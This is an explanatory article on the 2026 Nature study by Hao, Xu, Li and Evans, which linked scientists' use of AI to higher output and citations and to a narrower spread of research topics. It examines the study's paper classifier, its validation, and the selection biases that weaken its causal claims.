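# The 2026 Nature study on AI, scientists' careers and the narrowing of science

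## What did the study ask, and what did it report?

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, published in *Nature* on 14 January 2026, is a statistical study of how the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in the natural sciences relates to scientists' careers and the range of topics they work on. Its authors, Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu and Yong Li of Tsinghua University in Beijing and James Evans of the University of Chicago, analysed the records of 41.3 million papers. They concluded that scientists who use AI publish more, receive more citations and lead research sooner than colleagues who do not, but that AI-assisted research as a whole covers a narrower range of topics.

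The study belongs to the science of science, a field in which researchers use publication records to study how research works. The authors first posted it in December 2024 as a preprint, a manuscript made public before journal review. That version, which Gizmodo covered in *AI Could Be Making Scientists Less Creative*, drew on nearly 68 million papers and gave somewhat different figures from the published paper. *Nature* received the manuscript on 2 January 2025 and accepted it on 14 November.

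### Where the question came from

Evans is a professor of sociology and data science at the University of Chicago, where he directs the Knowledge Lab. He studies how groups of people arrive at knowledge, and he often does this by running computer models on very large collections of text. According to Noema's short author biography, *James Evans*, he is also a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute and at Google. Brown (2026), in *Using AI gives researchers a career boost*, adds that he leads a team at Google that explores collective intelligence. The authors declare the Google affiliation in the paper and state that the company had no role in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish.

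In *AI is helping individual scientists, study suggests — but not science*, a February 2026 radio report for NPR, Riddle traces the project to a conversation Evans had with a colleague a few years earlier. The colleague told him that AI was helping scientists get ahead, with more citations and better odds of running their own laboratory. Evans asked, "what does it do to science as a whole?"

Evans told Riddle that one person does no harm by relying on AI to analyse existing data and suggest where to go next, but that if everyone does it, they create a public goods problem. Economists use that term when people share a benefit that none of them has much reason to supply. Here the benefit would be a scientific literature that covers many different questions. Every scientist can draw on that variety, but a scientist who needs the next grant may do better by working where AI tools already work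 well.

The starting point at Tsinghua was a little different. In *Study says AI narrows research focus*, Zou (2026) reports from an interview with Li that the team wanted to understand how AI could be producing celebrated breakthroughs while other researchers had documented a decline in disruptive discoveries, which turn later work away from what came before. Li described a tension between individual scientists' efficiency and a feeling that research was converging. Xu, Li and Evans launched and designed the study, and Hao, a doctoral student at Tsinghua, analysed the data and prepared the figures.

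The AI study takes up two concerns from Evans's earlier work. In a 2008 paper in *Science*, he examined how citations changed as academic journals moved online. According to Gizmodo, he found that researchers cited fewer papers, from a smaller group of journals, and favoured newer work, although the literature had become easier to access. His group has also analysed 1.8 billion citations from about 90 million papers and concluded that breakthroughs have become rarer even as the total volume of research has grown, a result he discussed on a University of Chicago podcast.

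### The papers

The data come from OpenAlex, an online research catalogue supported by non-profit organisations. It grew out of an earlier Microsoft database, and in March 2025 it held records of 265.7 million papers, with their authors, institutions and citations. Hao and colleagues first selected the English-language papers that appeared in journals or conference proceedings between 1980 and 2025 and had a complete title and abstract, about 66 million in all. They then kept only papers in six natural sciences, leaving 41,298,433.

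| Discipline | Papers | Share of the 41.3 million |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 24,315,342 | 59% |
| Biology | 18,392,040 | 45% |
| Physics | 5,138,488 | 12% |
| Materials science | 4,755,717 | 12% |
| Chemistry | 4,209,771 | 10% |
| Geology | 2,380,666 | 6% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one paper can belong to several disciplines. OpenAlex tags each paper with topics by comparing its title and abstract with the titles of Wikipedia articles, and the authors traced each topic up to one or more of 19 broad disciplines. A study of how a drug binds to a protein might count under chemistry, biology and medicine. The table also shows that much of the science in this study is biomedical, with medicine alone accounting for well over half of the papers.

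The study excludes computer science and mathematics because most papers that invent or improve AI methods appear in those two fields, and the authors wanted to observe what happens when other scientists take up AI as a tool. A paper that uses a neural network to find tumours in scans is relevant to that question, but one that proposes a better neural network is not. The authors also left out the humanities and social sciences, including economics, psychology and sociology, to keep the study to the natural sciences. Engineering and environmental science are not among the six disciplines either.

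### What counted as AI, and when

In this study, "AI" means any method that has been called AI or machine learning since 1980, not just the chatbots that many readers in 2026 associate with the term. Hao and colleagues divide the period into three eras.

The machine learning era runs from 1980 to 2014. Its start roughly coincides with the publication in the 1980s of back-propagation, a procedure for training a neural network by working backwards from its errors. Typical tools were the support vector machine, which learns a boundary between categories of data, and principal component analysis, which reduces many measurements to a few. The deep learning era, from 2015 to 2022, begins with ResNet, a design that let engineers train networks with far more layers than before and that transformed image recognition. The generative AI era starts in 2023, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the first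 large language model that the public used widely.

The study assigns papers to eras by publication date, so a 2024 geology paper that used a support vector machine falls in the generative AI era along with a chemistry paper that used a chatbot. The first era lasts 35 years, the second eight, and the third a little over two, because the data stop in early 2025. Hao and colleagues call their analysis of generative AI preliminary.

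AI use grew from almost nothing between 1980 and 2025. The share of papers that used it rose about 11-fold in geology, the slowest of the six disciplines, and about 52-fold in biology, the fastest. The share of researchers who used it rose faster, about 135-fold in geology and 362-fold in physics. Growth sped up from each era to the next.

### Citations, last authors, classifiers and embeddings

Four devices carry most of the study, and a reader who knows them can follow the rest.

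A citation is a reference in one paper to an earlier one. Scientists cite work that they build on, compare with their own or dispute, so a paper's citation count roughly measures how much attention other scientists have paid to it. Citations matter to a career because universities and funding bodies often look at these counts when they hire, promote and award grants. Citation records also show which papers respond to which.

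In much of natural science, the first author of a paper is the person who did most of the hands-on work, and the last author is the head of the laboratory. Hao and colleagues follow that custom and treat the last author as the project's leader. They call scientists who have never been last author "junior" and those who have been last author at least once "established". They could misidentify leaders on papers that deliberately list authors alphabetically, so they estimated how common such papers are. Between 15% and 22% of papers, depending on the discipline, have alphabetical lists, but most of these are accidental, since two authors in random order will be alphabetical half the time. Hao and colleagues shuffled the names on every paper ten times to estimate how many lists would be alphabetical by chance, then subtracted that number from the total. Only 1.58% of papers appeared to use alphabetical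 order deliberately.

A text classifier, such as a spam filter, is a program trained on labelled examples to sort texts into categories. The study's classifier took each paper's title and abstract and estimated the probability that the research had used AI. It flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total. These papers are labelled "AI-augmented", and scientists with at least one are counted as AI adopters and all others as non-adopters.

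An embedding is a list of numbers that gives a text a position. Two numbers, latitude and longitude, give a town its position on a map, and towns with similar numbers are near each other. SPECTER 2.0, a language model trained on scientific papers and the citations between them, gives each paper a position using 768 numbers, and a computer can measure the distance between papers as it would between towns. Two papers on diagnosing skin cancer will be close together, and both will be far from a paper on the orbits of asteroids. The distances within a group of papers can therefore be used to measure how much ground the group covers.

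### The five headline results

Hao and colleagues put five numbers in the summary at the head of the paper, and nearly all the later coverage repeats them.

- AI adopters publish 3.02 times as many papers a year as scientists who do not use AI.
- They receive 4.84 times as many citations a year.
- Junior scientists who use AI become research leaders 1.37 years earlier, after an estimated 7.33 years instead of 8.70.
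- AI-augmented papers cover 4.63% less topical ground than the same number of other papers from the same discipline.
- The papers that cite an AI-augmented paper cite one another 22% less than the papers that cite a conventional one.

The first two ratios can be read in two ways. Hao and colleagues write that adopters publish "3.02 times more papers", which, taken literally, could mean 4.02 papers for every one by a non-adopter. In its news release, the University of Chicago instead writes "3.02 times as many papers", and Zhao (2026), in *AI has supercharged scientists—but may have shrunk science*, a news story for *Science*, words both ratios the same way. On this reading, an adopter publishes about three papers for each one by a non-adopter and receives nearly five citations for each one a non-adopter receives. Physics World's *Using AI boosts scientific productivity and career prospects,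 finds study* (2026) includes figures that illustrate the difference. Physicists who use AI receive an average of 183 citations a year, compared with 51 for those who do not, which is 3.6 times as many but, strictly speaking, only 2.6 times more.

The first three results compare people, and the last two compare papers. The 4.63% is the difference between equal-sized samples of papers with and without AI, not a measurement of how much ground science covered before and after AI. The 22% concerns citations between papers. Zou describes it as a fall in collaboration across disciplines, but the authors did not calculate it by counting collaborations.

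Hao and colleagues present the five numbers as an apparent paradox, in which AI tools widen individual scientists' reach while narrowing that of science as a whole. They suggest that AI-assisted work concentrates in the areas with the most data, where it speeds up established lines of research more than it opens new ones. They often use causal language, writing in the summary that AI adoption shrinks the range of topics, but they concede in the discussion that they "cannot fully identify the causal linkage" between adopting AI and scientific impact.

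## How did the researchers detect AI use in 41 million papers?

Every comparison in the study depends on identifying which papers used AI. OpenAlex does not record this, so Hao and colleagues inferred it from titles and abstracts. Yian Yin, a computational social scientist at Cornell University, told Zhao that people had been trying to solve this problem "for years, if not for decades".

The simplest way to detect AI use is to search papers for terms such as "neural network". But someone has to choose the terms, and the list goes out of date as the technology changes. A search also picks up papers that discuss AI without using it. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), for instance, reports that the number of papers referring to AI in the *Nature* group of journals rose more than seventy-fold between 2015 and 2025, to over 16,000 a year. Those papers don't all use AI, and their number also rises whenever the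 journals publish more.

Hao and colleagues instead trained a classifier on examples, so they didn't have to choose search terms. Some evidence suggests that this works better. In *An ensemble approach for research article classification*, which also tried to identify AI papers, a combination of trained models scored 0.15 higher than a term search on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1.

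### Training the classifier

The classifier is built on BERT, a language model that Google researchers released in 2018. BERT learned general English from a large body of text, partly by predicting missing words. Hao and colleagues then fine-tuned it, continuing its training on labelled examples of their own task. They trained one copy on titles and another on abstracts. Each copy estimates the probability that a paper used AI, and the classifier averages the two estimates.

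The title model processes at most 16 tokens (words or parts of words), and the abstract model at most 256. Many medical abstracts are longer than that, so the classifier can miss a method that appears only near the end.

Fine-tuning needs many thousands of labelled papers, far more than a small team could read. The researchers therefore used each paper's place of publication as a proxy label and trained the models in two stages.

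In the first stage, the team took positive examples from eight well-known AI journals and conferences, including *Nature Machine Intelligence*, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and the International Conference on Machine Learning. They kept only the papers that OpenAlex also assigned to at least one of the six natural sciences, which left 26,165. For negative examples, they drew 291,035 papers at random from the rest of the natural-science literature. Because the negatives outnumbered the positives by eleven to one, the team repeated positive examples until the two groups were the same size. They trained each model for 30 passes through nine-tenths of the data and used the remaining tenth to pick its best version.

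In the second stage, the researchers looked for more AI venues by running the resulting model on all of OpenAlex and averaging its estimates for each journal and conference. A venue qualified if it had more than 100 papers and an average AI probability above 80%, or if its name contained "machine learning" or "artificial intelligence". This gave the team 31,311 positive examples, and they trained for another 30 passes on these and 231,258 negative ones. The final classifier combines the best models from both stages. It identified the study's 310,957 AI-augmented papers, fewer than the team had reported in the first preprint.

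Because the labels came from venues, the classifier learned to recognise writing that resembles papers in AI venues, which is close to recognising AI use but not the same. Many papers in these venues propose new methods, and the study excluded computer science to avoid them. But a paper that OpenAlex tags as both computer science and biology can still enter the data through biology. If the classifier flagged nearly all of the 31,311 papers from AI venues, as its training makes likely, they make up about a tenth of the AI-augmented papers.

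The negative examples have a smaller flaw. If they used AI at the rate the classifier later found, about 2,200 of the 291,035 negatives in the first stage used it, but the classifier was trained to treat them as papers that did not.

### What the classifier counts as AI

To see which methods the flagged papers used, Hao and colleagues extracted phrases from the papers' abstracts and counted those that named an AI technique. The most common methods across all six disciplines changed over time.

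| Period | Most frequent methods in flagged papers |
|---|---|
| 1980–1990 | Expert systems, artificial neural networks, knowledge bases |
| 1991–2000 | Artificial neural networks, principal component analysis, expert systems |
| 2001–2005 | Artificial neural networks, support vector machines, principal component analysis |
| 2006–2015 | Support vector machines, artificial neural networks, principal component analysis |
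| 2016–2024 | Convolutional neural networks, support vector machines, random forests |
| 2025 | Convolutional neural networks, support vector machines, large language models |

An expert system is a program that applies rules written by specialists, and a knowledge base is the store of facts and rules it uses. Convolutional neural networks are mainly used on images, and random forests combine the votes of many simple decision trees.

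Large language models entered the top ten AI methods in sixth place in 2023 and rose to third by 2025. That year they ranked second in materials science, third in biology and medicine, sixth in chemistry and geology, and eighth in physics. Even in the most recent data, an AI-augmented paper is more likely to involve image recognition than a chatbot.

The lower entries in the lists include methods that many scientists would call statistics. Logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome such as whether a patient will recover, is in the overall top ten for 1980–1990, 2024 and 2025. Multiple linear regression appears in the chemistry lists. The lists cover only papers that the classifier had already flagged, so they do not show that using logistic regression alone is enough to get a paper flagged. Logistic regression is routine in medical research, and the classifier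 flagged so few papers overall that it probably passed over most of those that used the method. Whether such a paper is flagged may therefore depend on whether it describes the calculation as machine learning or as statistics.

The study applies the same label, AI-augmented, to very different papers. The team's examples of correctly flagged papers include a 2006 brain-imaging study that used independent component analysis, a technique for separating mixed signals, and the 2021 paper on AlphaFold, the system that predicts protein shapes.

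Other researchers have drawn finer distinctions. Ding and Lawson use two language models to sort papers into four groups, according to whether they develop AI, adapt it, use it as a tool or discuss it. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) uses a language model to extract the methods reported in each OpenAlex abstract, and separately counts papers that contain any of 60 AI-related terms. In two of the four broad domains it covers, the share of papers mentioning AI stays above the share using it. A yes-or-no classifier that responds to AI vocabulary could count some papers that only mention AI as using it.

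### The growth of AI use

Growth in AI papers ranged from about 11-fold in geology to 52-fold in biology, but it started from a very low base. For geology in the 1980s, the list of AI methods has only two entries, expert systems and knowledge bases. With so few AI papers at the start, a few wrongly flagged or missed papers can change these multiples a great deal.

The acceleration is easier to trust because it does not depend only on the first few years. Hao and colleagues plotted the shares on a logarithmic scale, where steady percentage growth appears as a straight line. The points lay close to a straight line within each era, and the lines became steeper from one era to the next. This held for papers and for researchers in all six disciplines.

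After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, monthly growth in AI use at first followed its earlier trend, then sped up markedly. The authors suggest that the delay arose because scientists needed time to take up the new tools and the resulting papers then had to pass peer review.

The share of researchers counted as AI adopters grew even faster, but this growth is easy to misread because the study counts everyone named on even one flagged paper, including people who did none of the AI work. A biologist who grew the cells for a project counts as an adopter if a colleague trained a neural network for it.

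### Checking the labels against experts

To test the classifier, Hao and colleagues took 220 papers from each discipline, 1,320 in all, and divided them into twelve groups of 110. Twelve annotators each labelled three groups without seeing the classifier's results. Each paper received three labels, and the researchers used the majority label.

All twelve annotators had a background in electrical engineering and computer science, which one combined with physics and another with biology. Eleven held doctorates and one was a doctoral student. They had between two and eight years of experience with AI. They were well placed to recognise AI methods, but their similar training may also have led them to distinguish AI from statistics in similar ways.

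They agreed almost completely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.964, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Against their majority labels, the classifier had an F1 score of 0.875. It scored 0.852 on papers from the machine learning era, 0.896 on the deep learning era and 0.892 on the generative AI era. Scores also varied by discipline.

| Discipline | F1 score, first group | F1 score, second group |
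|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.935 | 0.906 |
| Biology | 0.917 | 0.885 |
| Chemistry | 0.844 | 0.898 |
| Materials science | 0.881 | 0.855 |
| Physics | 0.835 | 0.862 |
| Geology | 0.826 | 0.857 |

Hao and colleagues also describe a geology paper that the classifier wrongly flagged as using AI. The paper was about how to represent and communicate "deep uncertainty" in assessments of climate change, and had nothing to do with AI. The classifier had given heavy weight to the words "representing" and "deep", which often appear in AI papers in phrases such as "representation learning" and "deep neural network". The researchers conclude from the high F1 score that such mistakes are rare and have little effect on their results.

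### What an F1 score of 0.875 can show

The F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged papers that really used AI, with recall, the share of AI papers that the classifier managed to flag. In terms of counts, it is:

F1 = 2 × correct flags ÷ (2 × correct flags + false alarms + missed papers)

An F1 score of 0.875 can result from different mixes of false positives and false negatives. If either precision or recall were perfect, the other would be 0.78. The validation tables give F1 but don't list precision and recall separately.

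The score also depends on how many AI papers are in the sample. If AI papers make up 0.75% of the literature, the share that the classifier flagged, a random sample of 1,320 papers would contain about ten. This sample had many more. The classifier scored 0.941 on a group of sixteen geology papers from the generative AI era. With one error, that score requires eight correct flags, because (2 × 8) ÷ (2 × 8 + 1) is 0.941. With two or more errors, it would require more than sixteen papers. So at least half of the sixteen used AI. The same arithmetic shows that at least 22 of 60 medical papers from the machine learning era did too.

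Hao and colleagues call the sampling arbitrary in one place and random in another, but AI papers must have had a far higher chance of selection than the rest. Sampling this way makes sense, because ten AI papers are too few to test a classifier. But a score from such a sample does not apply directly to all 41.3 million papers.

It also undercuts Zhao's report in the press that the experts confirmed the model was about as accurate as a human reviewer. If roughly two-fifths of the sample used AI, a kappa of 0.964 means that the average annotator disagreed with the majority on about one paper in a hundred, while an F1 score of 0.875 means that the classifier's labels differed from the majority's on about one in ten. The comparison slightly favours the annotators, because each annotator's own vote helped determine the majority, but that cannot explain a tenfold difference.

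A classifier can do well on a balanced sample and much less well on the literature. Suppose, using rates invented for illustration, that a classifier finds 87.5% of AI papers and wrongly flags 0.2% of the others. On a sample of 660 AI papers and 660 others, it would flag about 577 of the AI papers and about one of the others, for an F1 score of 0.93.

Now apply the same classifier to the whole collection. To flag 0.75% of the papers, it would have to produce roughly these numbers:

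| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI | 229,000 | 33,000 | 262,000 |
| Did not use AI | 82,000 | 40.95 million | 41.04 million |
| Total | 311,000 | 40.99 million | 41.30 million |

About 26% of the flagged papers are now false positives. The classifier has not changed, but there are so many papers without AI that wrongly flagging even 0.2% of them produces 82,000 errors. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. It also occurs when doctors screen healthy people for a rare disease and many of the positive results are false.

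The example assumes that the team chose the validation papers without regard to how the classifier had labeled them. They may instead have drawn some from the papers it had flagged and some from those it had not. The precision in the sample would then be a fair estimate for the whole collection, and recall would be the uncertain figure. If half of the 1,320 papers were unflagged, each of those 660 would represent about 62,000 papers in the collection. If the annotators had found AI in five of them, the classifier would have missed about 310,000 AI papers, as many as it flagged.

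The validation shows that the classifier can usually tell a clear AI paper from a clear non-AI paper. It does not establish what share of the 310,957 flagged papers are AI papers, or how many AI papers the classifier missed. Estimating both would require the researchers to publish their sampling rule and separate figures for precision and recall.

### AI use that abstracts do not mention

Because the classifier uses only titles and abstracts, it would miss some AI use even if it made no errors. A chemist who asks ChatGPT to write code for a data analysis will rarely mention it in the abstract, and a biologist may take a protein structure from AlphaFold's public database and name the source only in the methods section. Neither paper would count as AI-augmented unless something else in its title or abstract led the classifier to flag it. Hao and colleagues acknowledge missing "subtle and unmentioned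 forms of AI use".

This is probably a modest problem for the years before 2023, because training a neural network took effort and authors who had done it had reason to say so. Chatbots made AI easy to use and easy to leave unmentioned. Briefly's *AI tool detects LLM-generated text in research papers and peer reviews* gives figures from a screening of research submissions, though it is weak evidence because it is a news aggregator's summary. In 2024, 23% of the abstracts contained text that a language model had probably written. Fewer than 25% of authors disclosed AI use, although disclosure was mandatory.

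The study includes 4.8 million papers from the generative AI era. If researchers had used a chatbot for writing or coding in even a tenth of them, those papers would outnumber all the papers the classifier flagged from 1980 onwards, and most would be in the comparison group. For recent years, "non-AI" therefore means only that the authors did not present AI as part of the research in the title or abstract, though they may still have used it.

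### How labelling errors could bias the results

If papers are wrongly flagged as using AI at random, the errors tend to make real differences look smaller. Suppose papers that used AI received twice as many citations as others. If a quarter of the flagged papers were ordinary ones, the flagged group would average only 1.75 times as many, and the study would understate the gap.

But the mistakes are unlikely to be random. The climate paper was flagged because of its wording, and papers that share words with AI research may also share subjects, journals and readers. Papers selected partly by vocabulary may look more alike for that reason alone, which matters for the measure of topical breadth. The omissions are also selective, because authors are more likely to mention AI in the abstract when it is central to the work or when they expect it to attract attention. Part of any citation advantage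 may therefore be limited to papers that mention AI in the abstract, rather than extend to all papers that use it.

Missed AI papers distort averages over the whole period less. The comparison group has about 41 million papers, so a few hundred thousand AI papers among them would barely change its average. In the generative AI era, the comparison group is much smaller and hidden AI use is probably much more common. If AI help has similar effects whether or not authors mention it, the measured differences for those years will be too small.

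The share of flags that are wrong also changes over time. With the same invented error rates as before, about 70% of flags would be wrong in a year when 0.1% of papers used AI, but only 7% in a year when 3% did. Flags on the earliest papers could therefore be the least reliable. False alarms in those years would also inflate the starting point for measuring growth, making the rise in AI use look smaller than it was.

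For individual scientists, even random errors can create a difference where none exists. One flagged paper is enough to make someone an adopter, so each additional paper adds another chance of a false alarm. At a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, a scientist who never used AI would have a 1% chance of being labelled an adopter after writing five papers and an 18% chance after writing 100. Such errors would label some scientists as adopters just because they publish a lot, and so exaggerate the link between AI use and productivity.

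## Do scientists publish more and get cited more because they use AI?

Hao and colleagues compared both papers and scientists, and labelling errors distort the comparison of papers less. To compare papers, they took the 27.4 million in their collection with intact reference records and counted the citations each one received in every year after publication. AI-augmented papers received on average 98.70% more citations a year than the rest, and they received more in all three eras.

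The citation advantage is much larger among the most-cited papers. A paper at the threshold for the top 1% of AI papers receives 152% more citations a year than one at the same threshold for other papers. At the top 5% threshold, the gap is 48%. The gap nearly disappears among the least-cited papers, where the share with fewer than three citations in a year is only 2.49% lower for AI papers. A small number of extremely successful papers therefore probably accounts for much of the near-doubling in average citations, and a scientist who writes one AI paper is unlikely to get twice the usual citations.

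Review articles attract many citations without reporting new research, so the team removed them, along with letters, editorials and corrections. Among the remaining 24.9 million papers, AI papers were still cited more. The researchers also separated core citations, where a later paper builds on an earlier one, from passing mentions, and AI papers received more core citations too. The supplement gives that lead as 98.70%, the same as for all citations. An exact match is unlikely, so one of the two figures may be a mistake.

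AI papers are also more common in prominent journals. Journal Citation Reports, a commercial database, ranks journals by how often other papers cite them and divides them into quartiles. Among papers from before 2021, the share using AI was 18.60% higher in top-quartile journals than in journals overall, and 1.59% higher in the second quartile. These differences are relative, so if 0.75% of papers in all journals used AI, the share in top-quartile journals would be about 0.89%. The journal result is not independent of the citation result, because citations determine the ranking. Although AI papers get more attention by both measures, they have lower disruption scores than other papers.

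### Does the lead last?

A new technology can attract citations just because it is fashionable. To see whether this was true of AI, Hao and colleagues compared it with nanotechnology, which also started small and then spread through biology, chemistry and physics from the 1990s. Nanotechnology papers, which they identified by "nano" in the title, eventually fell back to the same citation rate as other papers of their age. The citation rate of AI papers rose faster than that of other papers in the first years and fell faster after the peak, but it stayed higher throughout.

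*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) also reports a lasting advantage, slightly larger ten years after publication than after three.

The growth of AI research could explain this lead, even if old AI papers were no better than old nanotechnology papers. Citation counts 20 or 30 years after publication exist only for papers at least that old, which appeared when few scientists used AI. AI research has grown enormously since, and new papers cite earlier ones, so a 1995 paper on neural networks has many more potential readers today than a 1995 paper on a subject that has stayed the same size. The supplement gives the example of two papers on predicting diabetes, from 2020 and 2021, that cite a 1988 paper about a learning algorithm called ADAP as a foundation. If AI research stops growing, its older papers may lose their lead, as nanotechnology papers did.

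### Comparing papers from the same field and year

The 98.70% figure also mixes papers from different fields and years. Scientists in some fields cite far more than in others, and newer papers tend to collect citations faster because there are more papers to cite them. AI papers are concentrated in recent years, so they would have a higher average even if AI made no difference. Splitting the data into three eras only partly solves this, because the first era lasts 35 years and most of its AI papers come near the end.

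In *Quantifying the Benefit of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research* (2023; final version in *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2024), Gao and Wang of Northwestern University analysed 74.6 million publications from 1960 to 2019 across 292 fields. They identified AI papers by phrases such as "deep neural network" in the title or abstract. In most disciplines, AI papers were more likely than others to rank in the top 5% by citations for their field and year. They also received a larger share of their citations from outside their own discipline.

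Field and year therefore cannot explain the whole advantage, but the part they leave unexplained may be much smaller than 98.70%. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, review earlier research and cite an average advantage of 10.32% over comparable papers. They warn that some of it may arise because AI is a visible, fashionable topic. Gao and Wang's results are consistent with that explanation, since the advantage tended to be larger in fields where AI was less common. AI may be more useful in those fields, or AI papers may stand out more.

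The amount of AI in a paper may matter too. *Translating AI into scientific impact* (2026) reports that papers with a larger share of AI-related references receive more citations over five years, but the fitted curve peaks when a little over half of the references are to AI work. This is consistent with the idea that papers applying AI to another subject do better than papers mostly about AI.

### Comparing scientists

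Hao and colleagues compared 5,377,346 researchers. AI adopters published 3.02 times as many papers a year as non-adopters and received 4.84 times as many citations. They led on both measures in all six disciplines. Dividing 4.84 by 3.02 gives 1.6, so adopters received roughly 60% more citations per paper. Most of the citation gap comes from the number of papers, so whatever explains why adopters publish more also explains much of why they are cited more.

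Many people in the database are students or assistants who publish once or twice and then leave research, which lowers the average for non-adopters. The team therefore repeated the comparison among 1,495,265 researchers who had published every year for at least five years. Adopters in this group published 2.40 times as many papers as non-adopters and received 3.88 times as many citations. Among the 525,716 who had published for at least ten consecutive years, the ratios were 2.41 and 4.31.

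Leaving out occasional authors thus removes part of the gap in output, but requiring ten years instead of five removes no more of it. But the requirement is loose, because scientists who publish one paper a year and scientists who publish twenty both meet it.

### One AI paper makes an adopter

The study counts a scientist as an AI adopter after one AI-augmented paper, so scientists who publish more have more chances to be counted as adopters. This would be a problem even if the classifier made no mistakes.

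Suppose that every paper has a 0.75% chance of using AI, whoever writes it. A scientist with *n* papers then has this chance of becoming an adopter:

1 − (1 − 0.0075)^*n*

The chance is 3.7% for five papers and 31.4% for 50. In a hypothetical group of 2,000 scientists, half write five papers each and half write 50.

| | Adopters | Non-adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists with 5 papers | 37 | 963 |
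| Scientists with 50 papers | 314 | 686 |
| Average papers per scientist | 45 | 24 |

AI has no effect on anyone's output in this example, yet adopters publish 1.9 times as many papers as non-adopters. If every paper receives the same number of citations, adopters also receive 1.9 times as many citations.

The ratio grows as output becomes more unequal. If nine-tenths of scientists write two papers and one-tenth write 40, the same calculation gives a ratio of about 5.5, well above the study's 3.02. But these examples count papers over a career. The study reports papers per year, and by that measure the bias can be smaller. If the scientists with 50 papers had careers ten times as long as the others, everyone would have the same annual output and the ratio would be 1. Real scientists differ in both annual output and career length, so we cannot tell from this arithmetic how much of the 3.02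 comes from selection. It does show that we should expect a ratio well above 1 even if AI does nothing for productivity.

Researchers could measure the bias by labelling 0.75% of papers as "AI" at random, recounting the adopters and calculating the new ratio. Only the amount by which 3.02 exceeds the new ratio could be due to AI. Hao and colleagues' published robustness checks do not include this test, but three economists have run a similar one on another study.

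### A test with meaningless labels

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, 2025), Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues compared how many preprints scientists posted before and after they began writing with language models. They dated each author's adoption from the first abstract that a detector flagged as partly machine-written. In *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2026), Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet objected that an author's first flag is most likely to come in a month when the author posts many papers. The month just before has no flagged papers by definition, so output tends to be low that month. Output will therefore seem to rise after adoption even if nothing has changed.

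The economists simulated 100,000 authors for whom AI had no effect and repeated the simulation 1,000 times. When they dated each author's adoption of AI to the first time the detector flagged their work, they found a statistically significant rise in 99.8% of runs, compared with 4.9% when they chose the dates at random. In real preprints, they then replaced the detector with a search for the words "data", "paper" or "find". Authors' output appeared to rise by about 45% after they first used one of these words, compared with about 43% after the AI detector first flagged them.

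Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, replied that the size of this bias depends on how many papers are flagged, and that a fair test must randomly flag the same share of papers as the detector does. In that test, scientists' estimated output after adoption was still about 13% higher with the detector's flags than with random ones. They concluded that the bias explained only part of the association, and they did not claim that AI had caused the rest.

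The same reply cites Hao and colleagues' paper as another comparison of adopters with non-adopters. The headline ratios in *Nature* (3.02 and 4.84) are in one respect more exposed to selection than the estimates in *Science*, because they compare different people, whereas Kusumegi's team compared changes in each author's output over time. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), which reviews research on AI-assisted writing and output, concludes that these studies "do not yet establish how much of this relationship is causal".

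### Other differences between adopters and non-adopters

Even without the lottery effect, adopters would differ from other scientists in ways that affect their output.

Differences between fields could explain some of the gap between adopters and non-adopters. Adopters lead within each of the six disciplines, but a discipline as large as medicine contains specialties with very different publishing habits. Medical AI papers cluster in radiology and imaging, for example. If radiologists publish more than nurses or surgeons, adopters in medicine will publish more than non-adopters whether or not AI helps them.

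Few scientists could have adopted AI in the 1980s, so the non-adopters also include many whose careers ended before it was common. Research teams have grown since then, so each paper lists more authors and each author has more papers. A typical scientist in 2020 would therefore have more publications than one in 1985 for the same amount of work.

Institutions and laboratories differ in money, computers, data and staff. A well-funded group can hire someone to train a neural network and can also run more experiments of other kinds. Such a group may have been successful first and adopted AI because it could afford to. Scientists with many collaborators also appear on more papers, as do laboratory heads, who put their names on much of their groups' work. Just one paper that uses AI can be enough to count them as adopters.

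Some very productive scientists in the data may be two or more people counted as one. OpenAlex uses a statistical model to group papers by author. If it merges two people with similar names, the combined record has more papers than either person wrote and more chances to include one that used AI.

### The matched comparison

Hao and colleagues recognised that successful scientists might be more likely to take up AI. To test this, they compared 11,019 scientists who first used AI in the third year of their careers with 1,926 who never adopted it but had received similar numbers of citations in their first three years. The adopters began to receive more citations from the third year, and in the tenth year they received 24.45% more than the comparison group.

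The team did the same for output, this time matching scientists by how many papers they had published early on. In their tenth year, adopters published 9.61% more papers. Both percentages are for that year alone.

| Comparison | Papers a year, adopters ÷ non-adopters | Citations a year, adopters ÷ non-adopters |
|---|---|---|
| All researchers | 3.02 | 4.84 |
| At least five consecutive years of publishing | 2.40 | 3.88 |
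| At least ten consecutive years of publishing | 2.41 | 4.31 |
| Matched on early record, tenth year of career | 1.10 | 1.24 |

Scientists who adopt AI publish 202% more papers in the headline comparison, but only about 10% more in the matched one. Their citation advantage falls from 384% to 24%. The two comparisons cover different people at different career stages, so these drops don't measure the effect of selection exactly. Still, the matched figures are a better starting point for estimating what AI might do for a scientist's career.

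Hao and colleagues do not consistently distinguish the matched figures from the unadjusted ones. After describing the matched result, they write that "AI itself contributes to the observed advantages". In the discussion, they write that AI adoption "helps individual scientists publish 3.02 times more papers", which attributes the entire unadjusted gap to AI. They later admit there that they cannot fully identify a causal link, which describes the evidence better than either statement. Riddle likewise told radio listeners that scientists could not be sure AI was the cause.

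### What matching cannot remove

Matching makes two groups alike only in what the researchers match on, which here was early citations in one comparison and early output in the other. Two scientists with the same number of citations after three years may still work in different fields, decades and laboratories. One may have just joined a large, well-equipped group that happens to use machine learning. Her output will probably rise after the move, and the estimated effect of AI will include the effects of everything else about the new group.

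Most scientists also have only a few papers after three years, and the number depends a lot on luck. If future adopters are more productive on average for reasons unrelated to AI, matching will often pair an adopter who had a slow start with a non-adopter who had a lucky one. Both would later return to their usual pace (regression to the mean), and the adopter would move ahead. The gap would begin to open when the matching period ended, in the third year, which is also when these scientists adopted AI, so the timing fits both regression to the mean and an effect of AI.

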